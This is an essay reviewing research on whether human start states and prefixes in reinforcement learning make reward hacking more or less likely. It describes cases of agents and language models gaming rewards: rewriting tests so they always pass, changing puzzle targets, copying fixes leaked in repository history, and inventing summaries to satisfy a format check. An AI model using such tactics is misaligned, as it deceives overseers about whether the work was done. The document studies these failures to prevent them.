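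Several human demonstrations could provide similar variety if they follow different routes. Five recordings of the same route would mainly differ in small details. Even with varied recordings, the policy may settle on whichever route earns rewards first. Keeping several strategies would probably require sampling start states from all of them throughout training and checking that the policy still uses each one.

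Some narrowing can also be reversed after training. Zhou and Li blended part of a late version of their network with the version from step 50, which increased solution coverage by 37 per cent without lowering pass@1. Asking the late model to use a different method did not restore the lost variety, and making its word choices more random reduced its accuracy.

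## Why would the start state change the odds of reward hacking?

The start state affects which behaviours an agent finds and in what order, though it doesn't repair a flawed reward. Starting from human-reached states can therefore steer training away from a reward hack or straight towards one.

### Doing without shaped rewards

One argument for resets is that they let designers avoid writing dense rewards, which give the agent frequent feedback. Ecoffet and colleagues call attempts to define such rewards a common cause of reward hacking. In their example, a household robot rewarded for getting closer to a coffee machine may knock over furniture or drive through a wall on the way. With resets, a sparse reward may be enough for the agent to learn, as it was for Go-Explore on the robot shelf task and for Nair and colleagues when their robot stacked four blocks.

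For language models, the usual dense reward is a process reward, which scores each step of a solution. A second network often does the scoring, and the model can learn to write steps that score well without reasoning well. *What Broke & Why* (2026) rates checking the final answer as safer than a learned process reward, but sparser. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) can use the final-answer check alone because it starts the model partway through a demonstration.

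Process rewards can make a model's output worse. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a model learning to edit video received a process reward as well as a reward for the finished edit. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the reward for the edit fell. Phasing out the process reward between updates 20 and 30 prevented most of the harm, but the final score on three types of task was about the same as without a process reward (0.568 against 0.559).

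However, some shaped rewards are safe. *Reinforcement learning with Demonstrations from Mismatched Task under Sparse Reward* (2022) uses a standard form that leaves the best policy unchanged:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s′ is the state that follows s, and Φ is a score that the designer gives to each state. The agent loses on leaving a state what it gained by entering it, so it earns nothing extra by going round in circles. If Φ is zero at the end of an episode, the extra terms add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the start state. This form adds no new hacks, but it doesn't remove any that the original reward allowed.

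Sparse rewards also have flaws. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes that a model rewarded only for correct answers can reach them through shortcuts or invalid reasoning. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* points out that when a task's answer is a single bit, a model that uses the wrong part of the input is still correct half the time.

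A simpler reward gives an agent less to game, but it doesn't fix bugs in the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes of surprising AI behaviour, distinguishes agents that game the reward from agents that break the intended limits of their environment.

Designers don't always use resets to simplify the reward. OmniReset and DeepMimic both combine chosen start states with dense rewards. The argument therefore applies only when resets replace a shaped reward that an agent could have hacked.

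### Learning the intended solution first

An agent may settle for a hack because it has found no other source of reward. If it learns the intended solution early by practicing near the goal, it may be less likely to adopt a hack it finds later, because it already has a method that works.

The common training rule for language models shows how this competition could work. It divides each attempt's difference from the group's average reward by the spread of rewards in the group. If a share q of eight attempts earns the reward, each of those attempts gets a learning signal of

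$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

A hack gets a signal of 2.47 when it is the only rewarded attempt in its group, but only 0.94 when half the attempts are rewarded. A prefix that makes correct answers more common should therefore weaken the signal for a hack.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used this formula in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* to help explain their results with a small model that learned mathematics from the verdicts of a judge model. Some of the judges they tested accepted worthless answers, such as a lone bracket. The trained model exploited such mistakes only on hard problems, where it seldom earned a reward by solving them. The experiment didn't use prefixes, and the researchers had to plant the worthless answers in earlier training because the model hardly ever wrote them on its own.

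They also predicted which worthless answer the model would exploit first. For each one, they multiplied how often the model wrote it before training by how often the judge accepted it. The model first exploited the answer with the highest product in all 12 main runs where hacking occurred. In several runs, another worthless answer later overtook it because the judge accepted that answer more often and the model still sometimes wrote it. An intended solution could lose its lead in the same way if a hack gets more reward and the agent still tries it occasionally.

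In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) found a similar delay when they hid the answers to mathematics problems in the prompts. Some hints gave the answer directly, while others took one to three steps to work out. The model took longer to exploit the harder hints, but its reward ended up close to the maximum with every type of hint.

The order of training problems also affects reward hacking. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes and measured when at least half of a model's attempts became hacks. Models trained on easy problems first reached this point earlier than with many other orders. They suggest this happened because the hard problems were grouped at the end, when there were few correct attempts to compete with the hacks.

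This result is about the order of problems, not start states. Moving the start point back gradually should avoid the difficulty, because the agent can already solve most of the task from each new point. The risk returns if training jumps to the ordinary start too soon.

A policy must also work without the help it had in training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that most of the models it tested hacked text games more often as the games became harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), even models that never used an exploit on the standard tasks sometimes did so on harder versions. An agent that learned the honest solution with a prefix may likewise be more likely to hack without it, because the task is then harder.

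### Staying near states that people visit

People usually write a reward with ordinary behaviour in mind. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a few self-driving cars meant to improve traffic for everyone. Average speed is a reasonable reward if the cars drive much as people do, because higher speeds then usually mean shorter journeys. Once training optimises speed alone, that relationship can fail, and the result may be worse than ordinary driving. Starting from human states should help by keeping more of the training in situations the designer had in mind.

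But a start state determines only where an episode begins. The agent can leave the human's route with its first action, and only the reward might discourage it. Resnick and colleagues' Pommerman agent learned to throw bombs although its demonstrator never did. Nothing in the method distinguishes a useful discovery like this from a harmful one. Short episodes keep the agent closer to states the human reached, but by the end of a reverse curriculum, each episode covers the whole task.

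Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise the agent for leaving familiar situations throughout the episode. In simplified form, training maximises

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \lambda\,D\!\left(d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{\text{base}}\right).$$

Here d is the share of time a policy spends on each combination of state and action, D measures how far the agent's shares are from those of a base policy, such as a model of human driving, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In four realistic settings, including traffic control, this penalty worked better than the usual one, which compares only the actions the two policies choose.

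Like the reference penalty, this one can limit the agent if the base policy is weak, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that loosening such a penalty can allow the exploits to return. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looked for a penalty strength that would favour a truly better policy over both a safe one and a hacking one, but in many of its small test worlds none existed. Resets are useful partly because the agent can do better than the person whose states it starts from, but the same freedom also allows it to hack the reward.

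### Flaws that random play would never reach

A saved game can start an agent fifteen minutes into Montezuma's Revenge, at a point random play would almost never reach. If that part of the game has a bug, an untrained agent can then stumble on it. *Position* (2024) tested whether restarts make an agent spend more time far from the ordinary start, and concluded that they probably help it explore when high rewards are far away, which can be true of faulty rewards as well as genuine ones.

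Resets also concentrate many attempts in the same area. Deng and colleagues found that giving a model more attempts at each problem could make hacking start earlier, probably because the model was then more likely to try a rare hack and learn from it. Starting thousands of episodes from the same late stretch of a demonstration could similarly make an agent more likely to find a rare bug there and learn to exploit it.

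Other kinds of start state carry this danger too. A successful human route probably exposes fewer flaws than Go-Explore's archive or a script, since those supply more unusual positions. Any agent that learns the whole task will eventually reach the late states anyway. Resets let it reach them earlier, which could be useful if someone is watching for hacks and can fix the bug before training continues.

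### A curriculum that advances on a hack

The rule for moving the start point can also reward a hack. Salimans and Chen move the start point earlier in the demonstration once a fifth of attempts match the demonstrator's score, regardless of how the agent earned its points.

Suppose the demonstrator earned 1,000 points in the last minute of a game. The agent finds an item that a bug lets it collect repeatedly, for a total of 1,500 points. Once this works in one attempt out of five, the start point moves back. From the new start point, the agent only has to reach the same item, so the start point keeps moving back. The finished policy may play properly as far as the bug and then stay there, without learning the rest of the demonstrator's route.

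Resnick and colleagues move the start point on a fixed timetable, so a hack neither speeds it up nor stops it. Florensa and colleagues choose start states by how often the agent reaches the goal, so extra points don't affect the choice, although a faulty test for the goal would. A designer could also require the agent to pass through some of the demonstrator's later states before the start point moves. The reward would still favour the bug, but if the score kept rising after the start point stopped moving, that would be a useful warning.

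### An exploit on the cliff walk

An invented version of the cliff walk shows how these effects combine. Its figures come from a hand calculation, not an experiment.

The goal is 20 correct actions from the start, with two choices each time. In one state, the wrong action leads onto a ledge instead of over the edge. Four correct actions along the ledge then lead to a faulty switch that also gives a reward. The exploit therefore takes five specific actions, so an agent that chooses at random from the state where the ledge begins completes it once in 2^5 = 32 attempts on average.

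The trained agent in the table has learned the path but has a 5 per cent chance of leaving it in each state. It has not been trained on the ledge, so it guesses there.

| Where the ledge begins | Agent | Average attempts to find the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| First state | Untrained, ordinary start | 32 |
| First state | Trained, ordinary start | 320 |
| After action 18 | Untrained, ordinary start | 8,388,608 |
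| After action 18 | Untrained, reset to that state | 32 |
| After action 18 | Trained, ordinary start | About 806 |

If the ledge begins at the first state, an agent exploring from scratch finds the exploit long before the goal, which takes about a million attempts to reach. If the start point moves backwards instead, the agent already knows the other 19 actions when it reaches the first state. From there, half its attempts lead to the goal and one in 32 leads to the switch, so it finds the goal first 16 times out of 17. This delays the hack but doesn't prevent it, because the agent still steps onto the ledge once in 20 attempts and then guesses correctly once in 16, so it finds the exploit after about 320 more attempts.

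If the ledge begins after action 18, an agent exploring from scratch needs 23 correct guesses in a row to find the exploit, which takes about 2^23 attempts. With 100,000 attempts, it would probably find neither the exploit nor the goal, so it avoids the hack only because it can't do the task. An untrained agent that starts at the ledge finds the exploit in about 32 attempts. An agent that had learned the whole path would also find it from the ordinary start, after about 806 attempts, since it reaches the ledge about 40 per cent of the time.

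An agent that explores from scratch can get stuck on an early exploit, even if the exploit's reward is very small. If it leaves the exploit 5 per cent of the time at the first state and then has to guess the other 19 actions, it needs about 10 million attempts to find the goal. An agent that already knows the path can compare the exploit's reward with the goal's, so what it does next depends on those rewards.

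This comparison includes the risk of falling. With a 5 per cent chance of a mistake at each step, the agent completes the 20-action path 36 per cent of the time and a fully learned five-action exploit 77 per cent of the time. An early exploit earns more on average even if its reward is half as large as the goal's. When the agent reaches a late exploit, only two actions remain before the goal, and it completes them 90 per cent of the time. The exploit's reward must then be at least 17 per cent larger than the goal's to earn more on average.

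Real agents don't always find hacks by chance. A language model may already tend to write a certain kind of worthless answer, which would make the exploit much easier to find than these figures suggest. But it still matters where the flaw lies relative to the start states and whether exploiting it earns more reward than doing the task.

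## What has been observed about reward hacking with and without human start states?

No published experiment appears to compare how often agents hack the same flawed reward when trained from human start states and when trained from the ordinary start. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It varied the share of training episodes that began inside human-written text but did not measure hacking directly. The other evidence is more indirect and consists of individual cases from games, and of language-model research that did not compare human start states with ordinary ones.

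### Cases from games

Two cases come from agents that restarted partway through Montezuma's Revenge. In one, Salimans and Chen's agent used a key that reappears. Victoria Krakovna's public list of reward hacking examples includes this as a flaw in the emulator, the program that imitates the original console. Salimans and Chen call it "a feature of the game that was unknown to us" and explain that the key comes back after enough time. If it also comes back on the original console, human players could use the same trick, and calling that hacking would be odd.

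The agent finished only slightly ahead of the demonstrator, so it gained little from the key. This is at most a mild case of reward hacking.

In the other, clearer case, Go-Explore found a bug in the game's treasure room that gave it unlimited points. The treasure room comes at the end of a level, so an agent that can't finish a level can't find the bug. But Go-Explore's start states came from its own search, so this is evidence about restarts in general, not about human start states.

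Agents that always start at the beginning also hack rewards. In the standard example of reward hacking, from 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The boat found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average, without finishing the race.

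Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter found two more exploits in 2018, in agents they trained on the Atari game Qbert. In the first, the agent lures an enemy into following it off the edge of the board. It loses a life, but the points for the enemy's death earn it a new one, so it can repeat the trick. In the second, the agent finishes the first level and then jumps around seemingly at random. The game does not advance to the next level, and the agent collects close to a million points.

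The second Qbert exploit shows that an agent exploring from scratch can find a flaw partway through a game. Qbert gives points for nearly every new tile the player lands on, so frequent rewards guide the agent to the end of the level. Montezuma's Revenge has long stretches with no reward, which makes its late bugs much harder to reach without restarts.

### Why the number of cases doesn't give a rate

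These cases can't show which kind of start leads to more hacking, because nobody knows how many agents of each kind trained without hacking. Suppose researchers had reported five hacks by agents that used restarts and 50 by agents that explored from scratch. If they had trained 100 agents with restarts and 5,000 without, the rate of hacking would have been five times as high with restarts.

Researchers also don't report every hack. A dramatic one, such as the burning boat, attracts attention, but a slightly inflated score may go unnoticed. People can disagree about what counts as a hack, as with the reappearing key.

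Even a complete record of reward hacking would not separate how often agents reach a flaw from how often they exploit it once they get there. In Salimans and Chen's comparison, the best agent without a demonstration probably played too badly to reach the treasure room, so it had no chance to exploit the bug there. A fair comparison would have to record how often each agent reached the flaw.

### Learned rewards in Atari games

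When a neural network supplies the reward, the agent can exploit the network's mistakes as well as flaws in the game. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. Each agent first learned to imitate recordings of an expert player. An annotator then compared pairs of 1.7-second clips of the agent's play, and a reward network learned to predict which clip the annotator would prefer. The agent trained on the network's predictions while the annotator kept adding comparisons, up to 6,800 over 50 million steps. In most runs, a program with access to the true score replaced the human annotator.

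To test the reward networks, the researchers took one from a successful run of each game, stopped updating it and used it to train a new agent. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score collapsed. When the annotator kept making comparisons during training, they saw only temporary hacking, because the annotator could mark down an exploit once it became common.

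This experiment didn't vary the start states. The agents in the main runs imitated human demonstrations but never started from states in them. Ibarz and colleagues don't state whether the new agents in the frozen-reward test also had demonstrations. The results show that imitating a person doesn't guarantee a sound reward, since the reward networks came from runs that used demonstrations.

Hacking persisted in the three games that the researchers had added because they are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, most pairs of clips contained no reward, so the reward network learned little from the comparisons. Starting some episodes deep in these games might have produced more useful comparisons and a better reward network. It might also have let the agent find the network's mistakes sooner.

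Human annotators introduced flaws of their own that different start states wouldn't have removed. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

### Restarts from human-written summaries

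Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies a similar method to language models. People compare pairs of answers, a reward network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to raise the network's score. Normally, the model writes each answer from the beginning. Chang and colleagues' method, DR-PO, instead works like this:

1. The program picks a human-written answer and cuts it off at a random point.
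2. The model continues from there.
3. The reward network scores the result, with a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage of training.
4. PPO updates the model.

In the main task, a model with 2.8 billion parameters summarised Reddit posts in up to 53 tokens. The researchers varied how many training episodes began partway through a human summary. GPT-4 then judged 600 summaries from each model against the human-written ones. The divergence in the table is the KL divergence from the earlier model.

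| Episodes starting inside a human summary | Reward network's score | Divergence | Wins against the human summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.14 | 15.08 | 60.7% |
| 25% | 1.28 | 14.77 | 61.7% |
| 50% | 1.28 | 15.63 | 66.5% |
| 75% | 1.25 | 14.32 | 64.3% |
| 100% | 1.47 | 16.65 | 68.5% |

The reward network's score and GPT-4's evaluation were both highest when every episode began inside a human summary. If the restarts had encouraged the model to hack the reward network, the score should have risen while GPT-4's evaluation stalled or fell. The model also didn't have to change much more to achieve these results. When the researchers grouped the test summaries by divergence, DR-PO scored higher than ordinary training at most levels.

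Each row comes from a single training run, and each win rate, based on 600 comparisons, has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The difference between 0 and 25 per cent could easily be due to chance. The difference between 0 and 100 per cent is more convincing because it also appeared in the main experiment, which averaged three runs of each method. There, DR-PO won 70.2 per cent of comparisons with a reward score of 1.52, and ordinary training won 62.3 per cent with a score of 1.17.

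A further test used news articles, which neither model had trained on. DR-PO's summaries beat human ones in 12.0 per cent of comparisons, and those from ordinary training did so in 8.5 per cent. A trick that only exploited the reward network's mistakes on Reddit posts would probably not have helped with news.

This is still weak evidence about hacking. GPT-4 may give higher scores for some of the same superficial features as the reward network does, in which case a hack could raise both scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes another check, in which researchers split the preference data in half and train a separate reward network on each half. The model trains on one network's scores, and the researchers use the other only for testing. If the first score keeps rising after the second has stopped, the model is probably exploiting the first network's mistakes.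 This check would miss mistakes that both networks learned from the same annotators.

All the runs also included the penalty for divergence, and Chang and colleagues' theory suggests that the penalty is what limits hacking. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the trained model does nearly as well by people's true preferences as any policy that the existing data cover. Errors in the reward network add at most

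$$\left(\sqrt{C_{\text{data}}}+\sqrt{C_{\text{drift}}}\right)\varepsilon$$

to the shortfall. Here ε is the size of the network's error, and C_data is smaller when the data cover the comparison policy better. C_drift measures how far the trained model could move away from the data, and it grows when the penalty gets weaker or training goes on for longer. The restarts help the model to optimise the reward, but in the theory they don't stop it from optimising the reward too far.

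Later prefix methods, including Qu and colleagues' POPE and PrefixRL, use problems with checkable answers and no learned reward network. Their results therefore don't show whether Chang and colleagues' finding would hold under heavier optimisation or with a weaker penalty.

### Reasoning training and specification gaming

Checkable answers haven't prevented reward hacking in language models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight tests in which a model can score well by doing something its users wouldn't want, which the paper calls specification gaming. In one test, the model has to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The scoring program checks only that every task has an answer in the right format, so a model can pass by inventing a summary of an article that doesn't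 exist.

In each of four pairs of models, the version after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems exploited the tests more often than the version before it, with relative increases of 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent on the coding tests and 43 per cent on the others. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder tests to exploit them.

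The comparison didn't vary start states, and the researchers couldn't examine the training runs of the leading companies' models. They therefore can't tell how much of the gaming comes from exploits that earned rewards in training and how much from the general style of reasoning that training produces. A prefix could change how often the model finds rewarded exploits, but it might make little difference to gaming that comes from the style of reasoning.

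### Hacks in the data used to start training

A model can also pick up a hack before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the Countdown number puzzle into a programming task with two files, one containing the puzzle and the other the test. A model can pass by solving the puzzle, by changing the target number, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. The researchers can check answers exactly against the original puzzle, so they know which passes are genuine.

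Researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. They then kept every solution that passed the test, including the successful hacks, as developers commonly do. Fewer than 200 of the remaining 15,599 solutions, about 1.2 per cent, were hacks.

Two of eight models learned to hack when trained by reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained the other models to imitate the o4-mini solutions before reinforcement learning. Two of these, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, hacked in more than 96 per cent of the final tests, while Llama3.1-8B still hardly ever hacked. In a further experiment with three smaller models, the researchers kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share of hacks. Models began hacking later when 5 per cent of the examples were hacks than when 10 or 20 per cent were.

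The examples may also have influenced which hack the model learned. After imitation and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which had only reinforcement learning, always changed the target number. The models also differ in size, so the examples may not be the only reason for the different hacks.

Khalifa and colleagues varied the imitation data, not the start states, but solutions used as prefixes can also contain hacks. *Reuse your FLOPs* defines a correct solution as one that earns the full reward, so a solution that exploited a flaw in the checker would count as correct. The paper's proof about the best policy therefore offers no protection against a flawed reward.

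A hack in a prefix should have a different effect from a hack in imitation data, because training doesn't reward the model for the words of the prefix. If the prefix ends after the test has been disabled, every continuation passes and earns the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. The risk is greater if the prefix ends just before the hack, because the model may need only one more line to complete it, and training will reward that line. Qu and colleagues think guided practice transfers because it covers states that the model can also reach without a prefix. If they are right, a hack learned in those states could transfer too.

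### Start states that contain the answer

Programming tasks for language models often begin from human work. The model receives a repository, which holds a project's files and their history, and has to repair a bug. Developers can create such a task by undoing the repair in the finished project, much as Florensa and colleagues worked backwards from a finished state. This can leave traces of the repair in the repository.

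*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes several such leaks in collections of training tasks:

- In SWE-smith, the bug was a recent change that had not yet entered the project's saved history, so one standard command displayed it and another restored the working code.
- SWE-Gym and OpenSWE included the project's full history, including the later version that fixed the bug.
- In 519 of 2,698 tasks from a collection called MiMo, the finished code was still on the project's main branch.

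Sixty of the training environments also returned some form of the reference answer to the model, most often in feedback or error messages. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) adds that building a project with the correct fix can leave behind files that reveal the fix. Models also installed newer releases of the software and copied the fix from them. The developers responded by clearing stored files and cutting off network access.

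These reports describe leaks and repairs and don't compare start states, but they do show a risk specific to start states made from finished work. A model that starts with an empty folder has no project history to search, though it may still find hidden tests or look up the answer online.

A written prefix can reveal the answer without stating it. Zhou and Li cut prefixes from their model's own successful reasoning on Countdown puzzles. The final model completed 61.7 per cent of the puzzles when the prefix stopped just before the first arithmetic operation in the answer, and 99.9 per cent when it stopped just after. In another test, on 29 puzzles, the model succeeded 1.7 per cent of the time when given only the numbers and the first operation, but 99.8 per cent of the time when given a full passage of successful reasoning. The rest of the solution was already worked out in that passage, so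 the model only had to write it down.

Zhou and Li varied the prefixes only in testing, and they counted correct solutions, not hacks. Still, a model trained on such prefixes could earn rewards for copying a plan instead of making one. This is why the openings in their main analysis came from a program. As a similar precaution, *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rejects hints that reveal the final answer or an important calculation.

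### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can also earn full reward by guessing an answer and checking that it fits, without deriving it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines this behavior on difficult science questions and suggests that reinforcement learning encourages it. When only the final answer counts, guessing is never worse than giving up, and a lucky guess earns as much as a proper derivation. The paper presents this as a conjecture and proposes a controlled training experiment as the natural next step. It does not compare start states.

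A human-written prefix could make a model either less or more likely to guess the answer instead of deriving it. The human's first steps may lead the model to a proper derivation that it would not have found, but they also narrow the possible answers, which makes guessing easier.

Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, compared training with and without prefixes, using equal compute. His method adjusts prefix length so that about half of the attempts succeed, then withdraws the prefixes towards the end of training. A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained this way solved 48.2 per cent of new problems without a prefix, compared with 30.1 per cent after ordinary training. Beliaev removed questions with only two possible answers, which makes lucky guesses rarer, but he didn't check the model's reasoning. He also assumes a reliable checker. If the checker were unreliable, a hack would raise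 the success rate and the method would shorten the prefixes as if the model had learned to solve the problems.

### Easier problems and hacking

A prefix makes a problem easier, so experiments on problem difficulty provide some indirect evidence. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that models trained on easier programming problems hacked less, and began later, than models trained on harder ones. Extending the training from 400 to 800 steps barely changed the hacking rate, so the easier problems reduced hacking rather than only delaying it, at least within that period.

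This seems to conflict with Deng and colleagues' result for easy-first training, but their models went on to harder problems, while the models in the other experiment trained only on easy ones. Prefixes might therefore reduce hacking only while they are in use. This is a guess, since neither experiment used prefixes.

### An experiment that could answer the question

A direct test would use one task, one reward and one planted flaw, and vary only the start states and the position of the flaw. Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles would be a good basis because a program can check whether a solution is real or a hack. Ten puzzles could form one long episode, rewarded only if the final test passes. In different versions, the test file would become editable at the first, fifth or ninth puzzle. People would record honest solutions that continue past that point without editing the file.

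Each version would need at least four groups:

| Start states in training | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Ordinary start only | Shows how often agents hack when they explore from scratch |
| States from human solutions | Shows the overall effect of human start states |
| States from the model's own honest solutions, at the same distances from the end | Shows whether it matters that a human reached the states |
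| Scripted states at the same distances, with more variety | Shows whether variety matters |

All the final tests would begin at the ordinary start. The main measure would be the share of attempts that pass the test without solving the puzzles. The researchers would also record how often each agent reaches the editable file, to distinguish agents that reach it and don't hack from agents that never reach it. If the cliff-walk example is a good guide, exploring from scratch should produce more hacking when the flaw comes early, and restarts should produce earlier hacking when the flaw comes late.

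Giving every group the same amount of practice would be hard because episodes that start partway through are shorter. Beliaev's model went through the training problems about 2.1 times with the compute that ordinary training uses for one pass. Extra attempts also give a model more chances to find a hack. The researchers could run the comparison twice, once with equal compute and once with equal numbers of attempts.

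The researchers should also measure how each group behaves before training. In a simple simulated model, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) kept the initial success rate and the initial share of hacks the same and changed only the rejected answers. In one case, the model's real accuracy soon began to fall while the model was still earning rewards. In another, accuracy and reward rose together throughout. Start states change correct, hacked and failed answers, so the researchers would need to count each kind separately.

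The experiment would need many runs, because Deng and colleagues found that hacking can begin at quite different times even when the settings are identical. If hacking takes over in 20 per cent of runs in one group and 40 per cent in another, detecting the difference reliably takes about 80 runs per group, or nearly 1,000 runs for four groups and three positions of the flaw. Deng and colleagues' 325 runs with small models took about 9,000 hours of GPU time, so at the same rate this experiment would take about 27,000 hours. Comparing when hacking begins, as well as whether it does, would probably reduce the number of runs needed.
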